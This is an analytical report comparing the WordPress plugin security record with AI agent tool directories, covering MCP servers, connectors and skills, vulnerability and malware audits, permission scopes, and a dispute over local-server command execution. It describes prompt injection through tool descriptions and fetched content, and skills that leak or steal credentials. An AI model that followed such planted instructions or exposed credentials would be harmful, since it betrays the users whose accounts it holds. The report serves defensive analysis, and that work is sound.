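# What the WordPress plugin security record teaches about AI agent tool ecosystems

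## How WordPress plugins and AI agent tools work

WordPress is free software for building and running websites. The core program handles pages, posts and user accounts. Site owners add most other features, such as a contact form or a shop, by installing plugins, which are third-party add-ons that run inside the site. The main source of plugins is WordPress.org, which runs a directory (a service that lists add-ons for installation) open to submissions from anyone. This arrangement has made WordPress very adaptable, but it has also given attackers a way into a great many sites, usually through accidental flaws in plugins and sometimes through their publishers' accounts. Security researchers have documented these failures for more than a decade.

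AI agents now gain abilities in a similar way. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. It acts through agent tools, which are functions, often written by strangers, that do things like search a mailbox or edit a spreadsheet. The directories that list agent tools are new, so the people who run them, or who decide what a company's agents may install, have little history of their own to consult. WordPress has a long history, but how far it applies to agent tools depends a good deal on how each system delivers strangers' code to users.

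### A plugin's path to a website

The developer of a contact-form plugin first uploads it to WordPress.org as a zip file of under 10 megabytes. The plugin receives a slug, a short name used for its web address, its code repository's address and its folder on every site that installs it. The slug cannot be changed after approval. A member of a volunteer team then reviews the plugin for admission. The team's *Review Checklist* calls for the reviewer to approve the name, check every file for guideline violations, test the plugin in a secure environment and email the developer about any problems. Developers can expect a first code review within 14 business days, according to *Planning, Submitting, and Maintaining Plugins*.

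Approval gives the developer a repository in Subversion, a system that stores successive versions of files. The plugin goes live as soon as the developer pushes code there. The team warns in the *Plugin Developer FAQ* that the only way to switch a plugin off after that is to close it. The developer chooses which files to push, so they may differ from those in the zip that the reviewer read.

A site owner installs a plugin from the site's dashboard, and WordPress downloads the files into the plugins folder. Once the owner activates the plugin, the web server loads its code along with WordPress's own whenever someone requests a page, and both run in the same process with no isolation between them. Plugins work through hooks, which are named points where the core program runs any function a plugin has attached. The WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents* describes a plugin of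 about thirty lines that changes the settings of three built-in WordPress functions so that outside AI programs can call them. The plugin is legitimate, and the core program has no way to block the change.

To release an update, the developer raises the version number and pushes the new files. Each site periodically checks with WordPress.org, where the directory's update service compares the names of the site's plugin folders with the slugs it hosts. If a name matches and the directory has a newer version, the site offers the update to its owner, or installs it if the owner has turned on automatic updates. A site running a privately distributed plugin could therefore receive code from an unrelated plugin as an "update" if the two share a folder name. For this reason, WordPress.org rejects new submissions that take the name of a widely used plugin hosted elsewhere.

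For most of the plugin directory's history, new versions went out immediately. Matt Mullenweg, who leads the WordPress project, wrote in *Protect The Shire* (2026) that submissions went through strict human review, but after that "you're on your own". Since June 2026, WordPress has delayed automatic updates by up to 24 hours, though site owners who update by hand still get the new version immediately (webhosting.today, 2026).

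Paid plugins often bypass all of this. The publisher sells the plugin from its own website, and the installed copy checks the publisher's server for updates. Smart Slider 3 Pro worked this way, and for about six hours in April 2026 its update channel carried a version with a backdoor (code that gives someone hidden access).

### An agent tool's path to a model

Most agent tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the protocol in November 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*).

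The official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates the exchange with a weather service. The application first asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name (`get_weather`), a tool description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema, which sets out the inputs the tool accepts (a city or zip code). The application gives the model these entries together with the user's request. If the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the tool and fills in the city, the application sends the call to the server, and the server returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The application adds this text to the model's input, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

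The user may not have chosen the tool or even known it was there. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. The model receives only the tool's description and schema, not its code, so whoever writes the description writes part of the input the model acts on.

A local MCP server is a program on the user's own computer, which the AI application starts and talks to directly. A remote MCP server runs on the publisher's machines and is reached over the internet. WordPress now works with both, through an add-on called the MCP Adapter. When someone asks Claude for information about their site, the model makes one call to find out which functions WordPress and its plugins have registered, and a second to run the right one. A plugin can therefore also be an agent tool. For sites on the public web, the instructions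 on the WordPress Developer Blog use a small relay program that runs on the user's own computer. The sample configuration is set to install the latest version of that program without asking for confirmation, so anyone who copies it may run different code from one launch to the next without having chosen to update.

A connector is an agent tool that links an AI application to an outside account or service, usually through a remote MCP server. To connect Dropbox, for example, the user selects it, signs in, and approves a set of permissions. The service then issues a token, a credential that lets the application act for the user without the password. Anthropic stores the tokens for remote connectors in its own vault. Claude can also suggest a connector during a conversation when a request seems to need one.

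A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form as a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description, followed by plain-language directions. One skill, ClawHub's *Anthropic Connector Submit*, is a checklist for getting a connector into Anthropic's directory. It calls for a test account with credentials valid for at least 30 days, but in Anthropic's current procedure a reviewer requests test access by email, and only for listings that go on to a fuller review. An agent following the checklist would do some needless but harmless preparation. The example shows that a skill's text serves the same function as a plugin's code and can go out of date in much the same way.

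### Who runs the directories, and how large they are

WordPress has one dominant plugin directory, while agent tools have several that do different jobs. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that the official MCP Registry had opened as a preview in September 2025, with a process for users to flag malicious or impersonating entries and for maintainers to remove them. Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP back the registry. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it holds metadata about each server (its name, where to find it and how to start it) but not the server's code. The registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but leaves security scanning to the package services that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries.

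Anthropic runs its own directory for Claude. Anyone on a paid plan can submit a remote server, which Anthropic automatically scans for compliance with its policies and by default lists as a "Community" connector. Reviewers then test every tool in some connectors, which receive a "Verified" label, though Anthropic states that the label is not a security audit. Users can also add any server by its address without using the directory. Skills and local servers can be listed only as part of a package that Anthropic calls a "plugin", which this report calls a "bundle" to avoid confusion with WordPress plugins. According to OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the ChatGPT Directory also uses "plugin" for listings that contain MCP servers, skills or both. ClawHub is the skill directory for OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

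WordPress.org hosts about 61,000 plugins, or 78,000 items including themes (packages that control a site's appearance). In June 2026, Mullenweg put the plugins' combined installations at more than 400 million, with 69 plugins on over a million sites each. There are far fewer connectors. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* counted 1,933 for ChatGPT and 535 for Claude at the end of that month, and the ChatGPT figure had nearly doubled since early May. But a single connector could reach a very large audience, since ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Skills outnumber both plugins and connectors. Jia and colleagues found 1.43 million public skills, nine times as many as three months before. Many are probably copies or near-copies, since 59% share a name with another skill. The software kits for building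 on MCP are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), but automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure gives little idea of how many people use them.

### What the two systems have in common

WordPress plugin and AI agent tool ecosystems both let strangers publish with few formalities, and both ask users to decide only once, at installation, whether to trust a publisher. That trust then extends to everything the publisher does later, and to everything done by anyone who takes over from the publisher. For example, a buyer with malicious intent acquired the well-regarded Essential Plugins collection and, with it, access to the WordPress sites that had installed it.

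Installed WordPress plugins and AI agent tools also change without any action by the user. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live on Claude and ChatGPT and found that 931 of them (37%) changed. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it has an interest in the result. Most of the changes were presumably ordinary product development, but by the end of the study, 21 connectors that could only read data at the start had gained tools that could create, edit or delete it.

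Very few users can check what they are installing. A shop owner does not read a plugin's code, but WordPress.org requires the code to be readable so that someone else can. Agent tools are often harder to check. The MCP Registry accepts closed-source servers, and users of remote servers receive no code. Skills are mostly written in plain English, but Jia and colleagues found that over 70% of the software packages that skills depend on come in through other skills. A user who read the whole skill they were installing would see no mention of those packages.

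### Where the comparison breaks down

WordPress plugins and agent tools are alike mostly in how people behave around them, and the differences are mostly technical. The largest difference is that a model acts on text. A misleading sentence in a plugin's documentation may fool a reader, but the site's software will not carry it out. In a tool description, the same sentence may change what the agent does next. So may a sentence in a tool's result, including one that an outsider planted in an email or web page fetched by a legitimate tool. Security researchers call this prompt injection. PromptArmor recorded 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, none of which required a change to the tool's code. Conclusions from WordPress about how much code inspection can reveal are therefore doubtful for agent tools.

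Remote tools can also change without users installing an update. WordPress.org can hold back a new version of a plugin because the files have to pass through its servers, but the publisher of a remote server can change it directly. Anthropic's directory lists both bundles and remote servers. When a publisher changes a bundle, Anthropic scans the new files and keeps serving the old version if they fail. A publisher can add a tool to a remote server without resubmitting it, and a reviewer is involved only if the publisher wants to edit the tool names on the listing page. The protocol lets a server notify applications that its list of tools has changed, but even an honest notice would not reveal that an existing tool now behaves differently. This makes WordPress's experience with release review, cooldowns and rollbacks hard to apply to remote tools. However, its long trouble with owners who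 never install security fixes may not carry over either, because a publisher who fixes a remote server fixes it for everyone at once.

A WordPress plugin that becomes malicious endangers the site it runs on. An AI agent may hold credentials for a mailbox, a file store and a payroll system in the same conversation. Each token carries only the permissions the user granted, so each connector may have little power on its own, but an instruction that arrives through one can prompt the agent to use another. Installation counts indicate fairly well how far a bad plugin reaches, but they would understate the harm from a connector that has few users and runs alongside more powerful ones. Checking tools one at a time also misses the risks of combining them.

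Process separation is the only difference that appears to favour agent tools. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can run in separate processes or on separate machines, so an installed tool need not have access to everything, as a WordPress plugin does. According to the protocol's documentation, each application maintains security boundaries between the servers it connects to. However, a local server normally runs with all the rights of the user who started it unless somebody has confined it. Results from every server also go to the same model, so text from one server can influence a call to another despite the boundary between them.

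A critic could go further and argue that the comparison draws attention to the wrong danger. The WordPress record consists mostly of accidental flaws in code on public web servers. Anyone can send that code a request, and attackers profit by scanning the web for sites that run a vulnerable version. Many connectors don't offer attackers that kind of target, because they lead to an established company's own service, which already held the user's files before any agent was involved. When something goes wrong, the tool may be working exactly as designed while the model, having read a planted instruction, misuses it. A directory that copied WordPress closely would spend its money on code reviewers and patches, which would not prevent this misuse.

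The critic is right that WordPress's vulnerability rates shouldn't be applied to remote connectors, and that code scanning can't be expected to do for them what it does for plugins. The argument is much weaker for local servers and skills with scripts, which put a stranger's files on the user's machine just as a plugin puts them on a site. It hardly applies to the WordPress cases in which publishers sold their plugins, lost control of an account or turned dishonest. Someone who buys a popular connector also acquires the ongoing permission its users have given, as the buyer of a popular plugin does. If the connector runs on a remote server, the buyer can use that permission without sending out an update.

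## Judging the size of the risk from published counts

Security companies regularly publish totals of the vulnerabilities in WordPress software, and since early 2026 researchers have done the same for agent tools. A vulnerability is a flaw, usually accidental, that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent. The totals measure quite different things, which makes it hard for anyone running a directory to judge from them how dangerous its listings are. Two audits of agent skills from early 2026 put the malicious share at 0.16% and 11.9%.

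### What the WordPress totals measure

Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) reports that researchers found 11,334 new vulnerabilities in WordPress software in 2025, 42% more than in 2024. Plugins accounted for 91% of them and themes for 9%, while the core program had only six, all of low priority. Patchstack sells protection rules, which block attacks on a particular flaw before the site's owner has updated. It judged 4,124 of the vulnerabilities (36%) serious enough to need a rule, including 1,966 (17% of the total) that attackers were likely to exploit on many sites at once. It considered attackers unlikely to try to exploit the other 7,210.

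Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 2,738 vulnerabilities for the first three months of 2026. At that pace a full year would bring about 11,000, close to Patchstack's total, though Wordfence's previous quarter had about 2,200. The two companies differ much more on severity. Wordfence rated 158 vulnerabilities (5.8%) as "high threat", about a third of the share that Patchstack put in its top class. Wordfence also released 22 firewall rules, whereas at Patchstack's 2025 rate it would have released nearly a thousand. The gap in rules probably reflects the products more than the flaws, because Wordfence's firewall also has generic rules that each cover a whole type of attack.

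A vulnerability enters either total only when somebody finds and reports it, so the totals partly depend on how hard people look. Both companies pay bounties for reports, and Wordfence handled the disclosure of 37% of the vulnerabilities it listed. In 2025 Patchstack directed researchers to paid plugins and themes, which usually get little scrutiny, and it attributes most of that year's rise in high-severity flaws to them. Many of those flaws were presumably there in 2024 too. AI also pushes the count up, because Patchstack describes it as increasingly able to find real flaws unaided. Patchstack also complains of invalid AI-written reports, but its reviewers should keep those out of the total. If an agent tool directory starts paying bounties, its count will therefore probably jump, even if its tools are no worse than before.

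Both firms also sell protection, so they gain when site owners are worried. That is a reason to examine the severity classes as well as the headline total, and to ask who defined those classes. It is not a reason to think the firms invent vulnerabilities.

Wordfence's count of infected sites comes closer to measuring harm. The company found malware on 474,000 sites in the quarter, which would be about 9% of the more than five million it protects. That share is not a reliable estimate for WordPress as a whole, because some owners presumably install a security plugin after a break-in. Not every infection comes through a plugin, since attackers also guess passwords (Wordfence blocked 16 billion attempts in the same quarter). The trend is unusable because the same page gives the growth in infected sites as 1.4% in one place and 100% in another.

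A count of new vulnerabilities is also a weak guide to what attackers use. Six of the ten flaws they targeted most on the sites of Patchstack's customers in 2025 dated from earlier years.

### Accidents and backdoors

The vast majority of the vulnerabilities in both totals are mistakes. The two most common types in Wordfence's list are missing authorization, where a plugin fails to check that a user is allowed to do something, and cross-site scripting, where it lets an outsider insert a script into a page. Together they make up 54% of the quarter's vulnerabilities. A backdoor in a plugin with a million installations would add one entry to such a list, the same as a minor oversight in a plugin with fifty.

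Accidental flaws and backdoors need different, sometimes opposite, defences. When a flaw is accidental, the publisher should fix it and get the fix to users quickly. A backdoor often comes from the publisher, or from someone using the publisher's account, and quick delivery spreads it, as happened with Smart Slider 3 Pro. A directory can reduce accidental flaws by paying for bug reports, but to guard against backdoors it needs to know who controls each account and what each new version contains. A combined figure is little help in deciding how to divide a budget between the two.

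### Why two audits of skills differ by a factor of 75

The lower of the two figures comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which counted only deliberate attacks. In January 2026, the team collected 98,380 skills from two websites that index skills published on GitHub. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that gathers passwords, and had a language model check the written instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 candidates. The team ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the credentials to an outside address. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the skills collected, or about one in 630.

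The higher figure covers a single directory, ClawHub. In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi reports that its researcher Oren Yomtov and his AI agent audited all 2,857 skills then listed there and judged 341 (11.9%) malicious. That rate is roughly 75 times the one Liu and colleagues found. Of the 341 skills, 335 apparently came from one campaign that mostly tricked users into installing malware.

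Much of the gap arises because the studies sampled different populations. Liu and colleagues used indexes of public skills from all over GitHub, while Koi examined one upload site that an attacker had just flooded. A single attacker also dominates each set of results. Without the main campaign, Koi's count falls to 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. In the other study, one publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 malicious skills, and the rate without that publisher is 0.07%. Excluding both reduces the gap from a factor of 75 to about three. Koi's 11.9% is accurate for what people browsing ClawHub that week encountered, but it mostly reflects how many copies one attacker uploaded.

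The date of a count matters nearly as much. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700, so the rate was under 8%. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawHub Security Signals* that at the end of May, ClawHub's own automated review classed 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious, or 0.3%. They warn against reading this as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. By the May count, Koi had also sent ClawHub its list for removal. A snapshot leaves out skills the directory has already deleted, even if people installed them first, so a directory that removes malicious skills late can look as safe as one that never accepted them.

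Published counts also depend on how an auditor defines "malicious" and how much proof it requires. Snyk, another security company, audited ClawHub in the same month as Koi. Its paper, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), reports a scan of 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and a manual check of the flagged ones that confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9%). *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit of 2,556 skills for the same agent, found 49 "likely malicious", also 1.9%. Yet Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for OpenClaw skills in the first weeks after the platform's release. ClawHub's own "malicious" class is broader in another way, since it includes a browser skill that openly offers to get past websites' bot detection, even though the person who installs it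 is not the victim.

Even the most careful of these numbers is a lower bound. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks their tests had missed. If the same share held across all 4,130, there would be about 80 more malicious skills, and the rate would rise to 0.24%. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60 seconds of testing. A dormant trigger doesn't prove malice, but if every skill with one were malicious, the rate would be about 4%.

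### Why a scanner's flags are not a rate

The most alarming figures usually come from automated scanners, before any human has confirmed them. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gathered 238,180 skills and found that scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of them, depending on the scanner and the directory. They then took 2,887 skills that two scanners had both flagged and compared each with the software project it belonged to. Only 15 still looked suspicious. That is 0.52% of a sample of flagged skills, so it doesn't measure the share of all skills that are malicious. The sample also left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place.

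A scanner's flag rate can reveal little about how many skills are malicious. In the tests for *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a Cisco scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills, but also 33 of 60 harmless ones. Suppose it scanned a directory of 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% were malicious. At those rates, it would flag about 146 of the 160 malicious skills and about 54,900 harmless ones, for a total of 55% of the directory. If 11.9% were malicious, it would flag 59%. The share of malicious skills would be roughly 75 times higher, but the flag rate would rise by only about four percentage points.

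Sixty harmless skills is a small sample, and the results depend heavily on the scanner's settings. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner, configured differently, flagged 1.1% of harmless skills but caught only 2.5% of malicious ones. A flag rate means little unless someone has measured how often the scanner is wrong.

### The audits of MCP servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), the best audit of MCP servers so far, measures this. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP Registry in August 2026. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness. Kraishan then checked 42 flagged cases from each of the seven classes that produced any, and multiplied each class's flag rate by the share of checked flags that were correct. For command injection, where an outsider can get a server to run commands,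 the scanner flagged 1.06% of servers, but only 7 of the 42 checked flags were real, so the corrected rate is 0.18%. For all high-severity weaknesses, the rate falls from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

Most of that 7.6% is accidental. The typical problem is a server that accepts connections without checking who is calling, often because a template came with that setting. The scanner found no tool poisoning, meaning instructions hidden in a tool description to manipulate the model, but it could only have recognised undisguised cases. The audit also relied on one person for all its manual checks. A third of the registry's servers had no code to scan, so the result can't be extended to closed-source connectors.

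An earlier study of other registries, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025), also found many more flaws than apparent attacks. It identified 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers but ran this analysis on only some of them, so dividing 833 by the full total would understate the rate.

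Counting flaws instead of servers gives larger numbers. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, produced 27,123 reports of flaws from 10,121 servers, and reproduced 124 of a sample of 150. Nearly a third of the reports concern combinations of tools, such as one that writes a file and another that runs it, which a search for flaws in single tools would miss. One server can generate many reports, so the total can't be turned into a share of unsafe servers, as the team points out. The set of servers is also unstable. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of the 464 live servers found in one survey were missing from the next, three days later.

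### Counting installs instead of listings

All of these audits count listings, but users concentrate on a few listings. Holzbauer and colleagues found that only 755 of 62,219 skills on the directory skills.sh had more than 1,000 installs. Half the servers in Kraishan's audit had no stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. Snyk told readers in *ToxicSkills* (2026) that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That figure is the share of listed skills with a critical finding, and none of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh had one. For someone who installs mostly popular skills, the chance was probably much lower.

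A directory operator would do better to track malicious installs per million, meaning how many of every million installs in a month delivered a version later confirmed as malicious. Suppose the 335 listings in the ClawHub campaign had drawn 20 installs each in a month with ten million installs overall. (These install figures are invented.) The rate would be 670 per million, or 0.07%, even though the campaign made up 11.7% of the listings. A count of listings can also understate the risk. One compromised plugin among WordPress.org's 61,000 is 0.0016% of the directory, but if it were one of the 69 plugins with over a million sites each, it would account for about 2,500 of every million plugin installations.

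An automatic update should count as an install, because a compromised update reaches people who originally chose a clean version. Users never download a remote server, so the nearest equivalent to an install is an account connected while the server was malicious. Operators will have to revise the figures for earlier months as they discover more bad versions, so they need to keep install records for tools they have removed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with large download counts and warn that publishers can inflate these counts, so operators should count distinct accounts where possible.

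Accidental flaws need a separate measure, such as the share of active installations running a version with a flaw that attackers are known to exploit. Unlike Patchstack's annual total, this share would not rise just because more researchers looked for flaws, and it would fall when users installed the fixes.

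## Limiting what an installed tool can do

Directory operators can't tell in advance which tools will turn out to be flawed or malicious, so it helps to limit what each tool can access. WordPress puts almost no such limits on plugins, because its detailed permission system applies to users but not to plugins.

### Why a WordPress plugin can do anything

WordPress gives every user a role, such as subscriber, contributor, editor or administrator. Each role carries a set of capabilities, named rights such as `edit_posts` (writing and editing posts) or `manage_options` (changing the site's settings). Before acting on a request, the code that handles it should check that the person making it has the required capability. The WordPress project writes these checks for the core program, but plugin developers have to remember to write them for their own code.

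No comparable check applies to the plugin itself. Its code uses the same database password as the core program. A plugin that only displays a shop's opening hours can therefore read customers' orders, create an administrator account or, if the server's file permissions allow, rewrite other plugins.

This is why a mistake in a minor plugin can give an attacker control of the whole site. SureTriggers, which links WordPress to other online services, had about 100,000 installations when Wordfence published a flaw in it in April 2025. The plugin accepted outside requests that carried a secret key, which it compared with the key in the site's settings. It did not check whether the stored key was blank, as it was when an owner had activated the plugin but not yet connected it to an account. Owners lost control of such sites because a stranger could send a blank key and create an administrator account.

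Patchstack ranks this flaw third among the flaws attackers targeted most on its customers' sites in 2025, and another flaw in SureTriggers fifth. The seventh, in a marketing plugin, let outsiders install other plugins of their choice. The most exploited type of flaw that year was broken access control, meaning missing or faulty checks on who may do what. Ordinary web firewalls are poor at stopping these attacks because the requests look like normal traffic from a logged-in user. When Patchstack tested web hosting companies' defences, they blocked 26% of its attacks. Patchstack sells a competing product, so this figure warrants some caution.

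WordPress has never had a system that required plugins to declare the access they need and limited them to that access. Introducing one now would probably break a large share of the plugins in the directory, because their developers have always had full access. Agent tools are new enough to avoid that problem, but any evidence on whether permissions work has to come from outside WordPress.

### What permissions did for browser extensions

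Browser extensions are the closest comparison, since they are also small add-ons by strangers that run inside a program people use all day. Early Firefox extensions had all the powers of the browser, much as plugins have all the powers of a site. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth, Felt and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 25 popular extensions and found that only three needed that much power. Chrome's extension platform, which Google introduced in 2009, required each extension to declare which websites and browser functions it would use. Chrome showed the user a warning based on that list and blocked everything not on it.

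*An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) examined 100 Chrome extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Chrome's permission system substantially reduced the severity of about half the flaws in the extensions' most privileged part, because an attacker who took over an extension gained only the access it had declared. WordPress doesn't limit plugins this way, so flaws in them get no such reduction in severity.

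The warnings were much less useful. In *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (2011), Felt, Greenwood and Wagner studied 1,000 Chrome extensions and a set of Android apps. Nearly all asked for less than full access, but requests for dangerous permissions were so common that a warning could hardly help even an attentive user spot malware. Another team led by Felt examined 940 Android apps in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011) and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need, often apparently because the documentation had confused the developer. When Felt and others observed and surveyed Android users the following year, only 17% paid attention to permissions during an installation, and 3% of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

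These studies are more than a decade old, and half of them concern phones, but they distinguish two things that are often both called "permissions". The platform can enforce limits that protect even users who never think about them, whereas a consent request protects only users who read it and becomes less effective each time it is repeated. Permission systems are therefore well suited to limiting the harm from honest but careless developers, while a malicious developer can ask for broad access and expect most people to agree.

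### Scopes and tokens for remote tools

Remote MCP servers have something fairly close to extension permissions. The protocol's current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users let one service access their account on another. The application first contacts the server without a token. The server rejects the request and lists the scopes it requires, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. The application then sends the user to a sign-in page and, once the user approves, receives a token for those scopes. If the user later asks the agent to save a file, the server can reject that request too, this time listing `files:write`, and the application asks the user for the wider permission.

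This lets a tool start read-only and gain write access when someone first needs it. Each token also works with only one server. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass the application's token on to another service. A thief who steals a calendar token can't use it to open the file store, whereas all the plugins on a WordPress site share one database password.

The arrangement has some large gaps. The protocol makes authorization optional, and a server that does use it may leave out the scopes when it refuses the first request. The application then asks for every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* tells developers to keep that list to the minimum for basic use, and counts publishing every possible scope among the common mistakes. It defends the fallback by arguing that a general-purpose application lacks enough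 information about each service to choose scopes, so the sign-in service and the user should decide. But users are likely to ignore the list on a consent screen, as they did with permissions on Android phones. Someone at the directory could compare the scopes with the tools on offer once for everyone, and is much better placed to notice when a calendar tool requests permission to delete files.

Scopes also restrict the agent more than the publisher, who runs the server and decides what `files:read` covers. The same guidance lists silently changing a scope's meaning as another common mistake. After such a change, the user's old approval would apply to the new meaning.

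The latest version of the protocol came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as hardening authorization. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, one change makes applications check the sign-in service's identity when a response includes it, which makes it harder for a malicious service to collect credentials meant for an honest one. But Kale, who has built agent systems on MCP for two years, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the new version moves enforcement from the protocol to individual developers. Both descriptions can be right, since stricter rules may still depend on each developer to apply them.

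### Local tools and the credentials around them

These rules do not cover local servers. Under the specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment (the settings that the user's account makes available to the programs it starts). The same is usually true of skills with scripts, which run on the user's machine and can read whatever the agent can read, including passwords and keys for unrelated services. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program has power because of where it runs, not because someone granted it that power for a purpose.

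Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured one consequence in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. They took a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills that SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, listed on 12 February 2026. Using keyword searches and analysis of the code and instructions, they identified 3,156 that handled credentials in a potentially unsafe way. They ran each of these in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using fake credentials that carried a marker unique to that skill. Each skill ran three times on the kind of task it advertised and three more times with a hostile instruction planted in material it would read, such as a web page. Three researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had done something suspicious.

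The researchers cleared 907 skills and confirmed credential leaks in 520 others, or 3.1% of the sample. If the sample is representative, about 5,200 skills on the marketplace leaked credentials. Of the 520 confirmed cases, 437 were due to carelessness and 83 to malice.

Developers often print values to the screen while testing, and the most common mistake was publishing a skill that still printed sensitive information, as 352 of the 437 careless skills did. In a conventional program, that output might sit unread in a log. An agent's software typically feeds it back to the model, so a printed password becomes part of the text the model is working with, and anyone who can manipulate the model can ask for it. Of the careless skills, 237 behaved more or less properly in normal use and leaked when the researchers planted hostile text.

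The study counts several kinds of exposure as leaks. In 394 of the 520 skills, credentials leaked through printed output, which normally reaches only the model and the user. That is dangerous, but an attacker still has to retrieve them. In 68 skills, the code sent credentials to an attacker's address. The total could be too low, since the keyword search dropped 8,343 skills before anyone ran them, and each test run stopped after two minutes.

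Narrower access would have helped with only some of these skills. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts and quietly sent the contents of the user's credentials file to an outsider. A forecast doesn't require that file, so a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts which files and network addresses a program can use) could have stopped the theft even if nobody had recognised the skill as malicious. Another skill, for Google's office programs, printed its own access tokens. It needed those tokens to work, so a sandbox could not have withheld them. But if each tool has its own credential with narrow scopes, such a leak exposes one account rather than everything on the machine.

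The protocol's guidance recommends, but does not require, sandboxes for local servers, with restricted access to files and the network and a way for users to grant more. It does require an application that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command it is about to run, warn that the command is potentially dangerous, and wait for approval. Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server*, the proposal to add protections of this kind, warned that users grow comfortable running anything labelled "MCP server". Experience with browsers and phones suggests that sandboxes protect users better than the consent step the protocol requires.

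### The dispute over local MCP servers

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that this looseness was a flaw in the protocol itself. The paper concerns the official software kits for MCP. To start a local server, an application gives the kit a command, and the kit runs it without checking that it belongs to an MCP server. If it doesn't belong to one, the application reports an error, but only after the command has run.

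This matters when an outsider can influence the command. OX found AI products that accepted the command from a settings page, in some cases without a login. It reports running commands on six live platforms and lists ten vulnerabilities in different products. It rates nine of them critical and marks three as patched. It puts the exposure at more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers, "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances and over 150 million downloads. The server count is the most informative of these figures, since the number of instances is an estimate and downloads are a poor measure of use.

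OX asked Anthropic to change the kits, but Anthropic declined. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic told OX in January that running the command is an explicit part of how local servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". OX made this wording public. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic had made no separate public statement and had not answered a request for comment. Anthropic did revise its guidance to advise using such servers "with caution", according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*.

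The case for leaving the kits alone is stronger than that brief answer suggests. The feature is meant to start a local server, which is a program. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a malicious local server can already run any code it likes, because the user has launched it, and that the kit's local connection "is not a sandbox". LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents, likewise says that whoever builds an application must check input from untrusted sources. One of OX's proposed remedies, a list of permitted commands, would also be less effective than it sounds. Many local servers start through general-purpose launchers that fetch and run whatever package the command names, so permitting the launcher permits nearly everything. OX's own table includes a product whose list of permitted commands an attacker could bypass.

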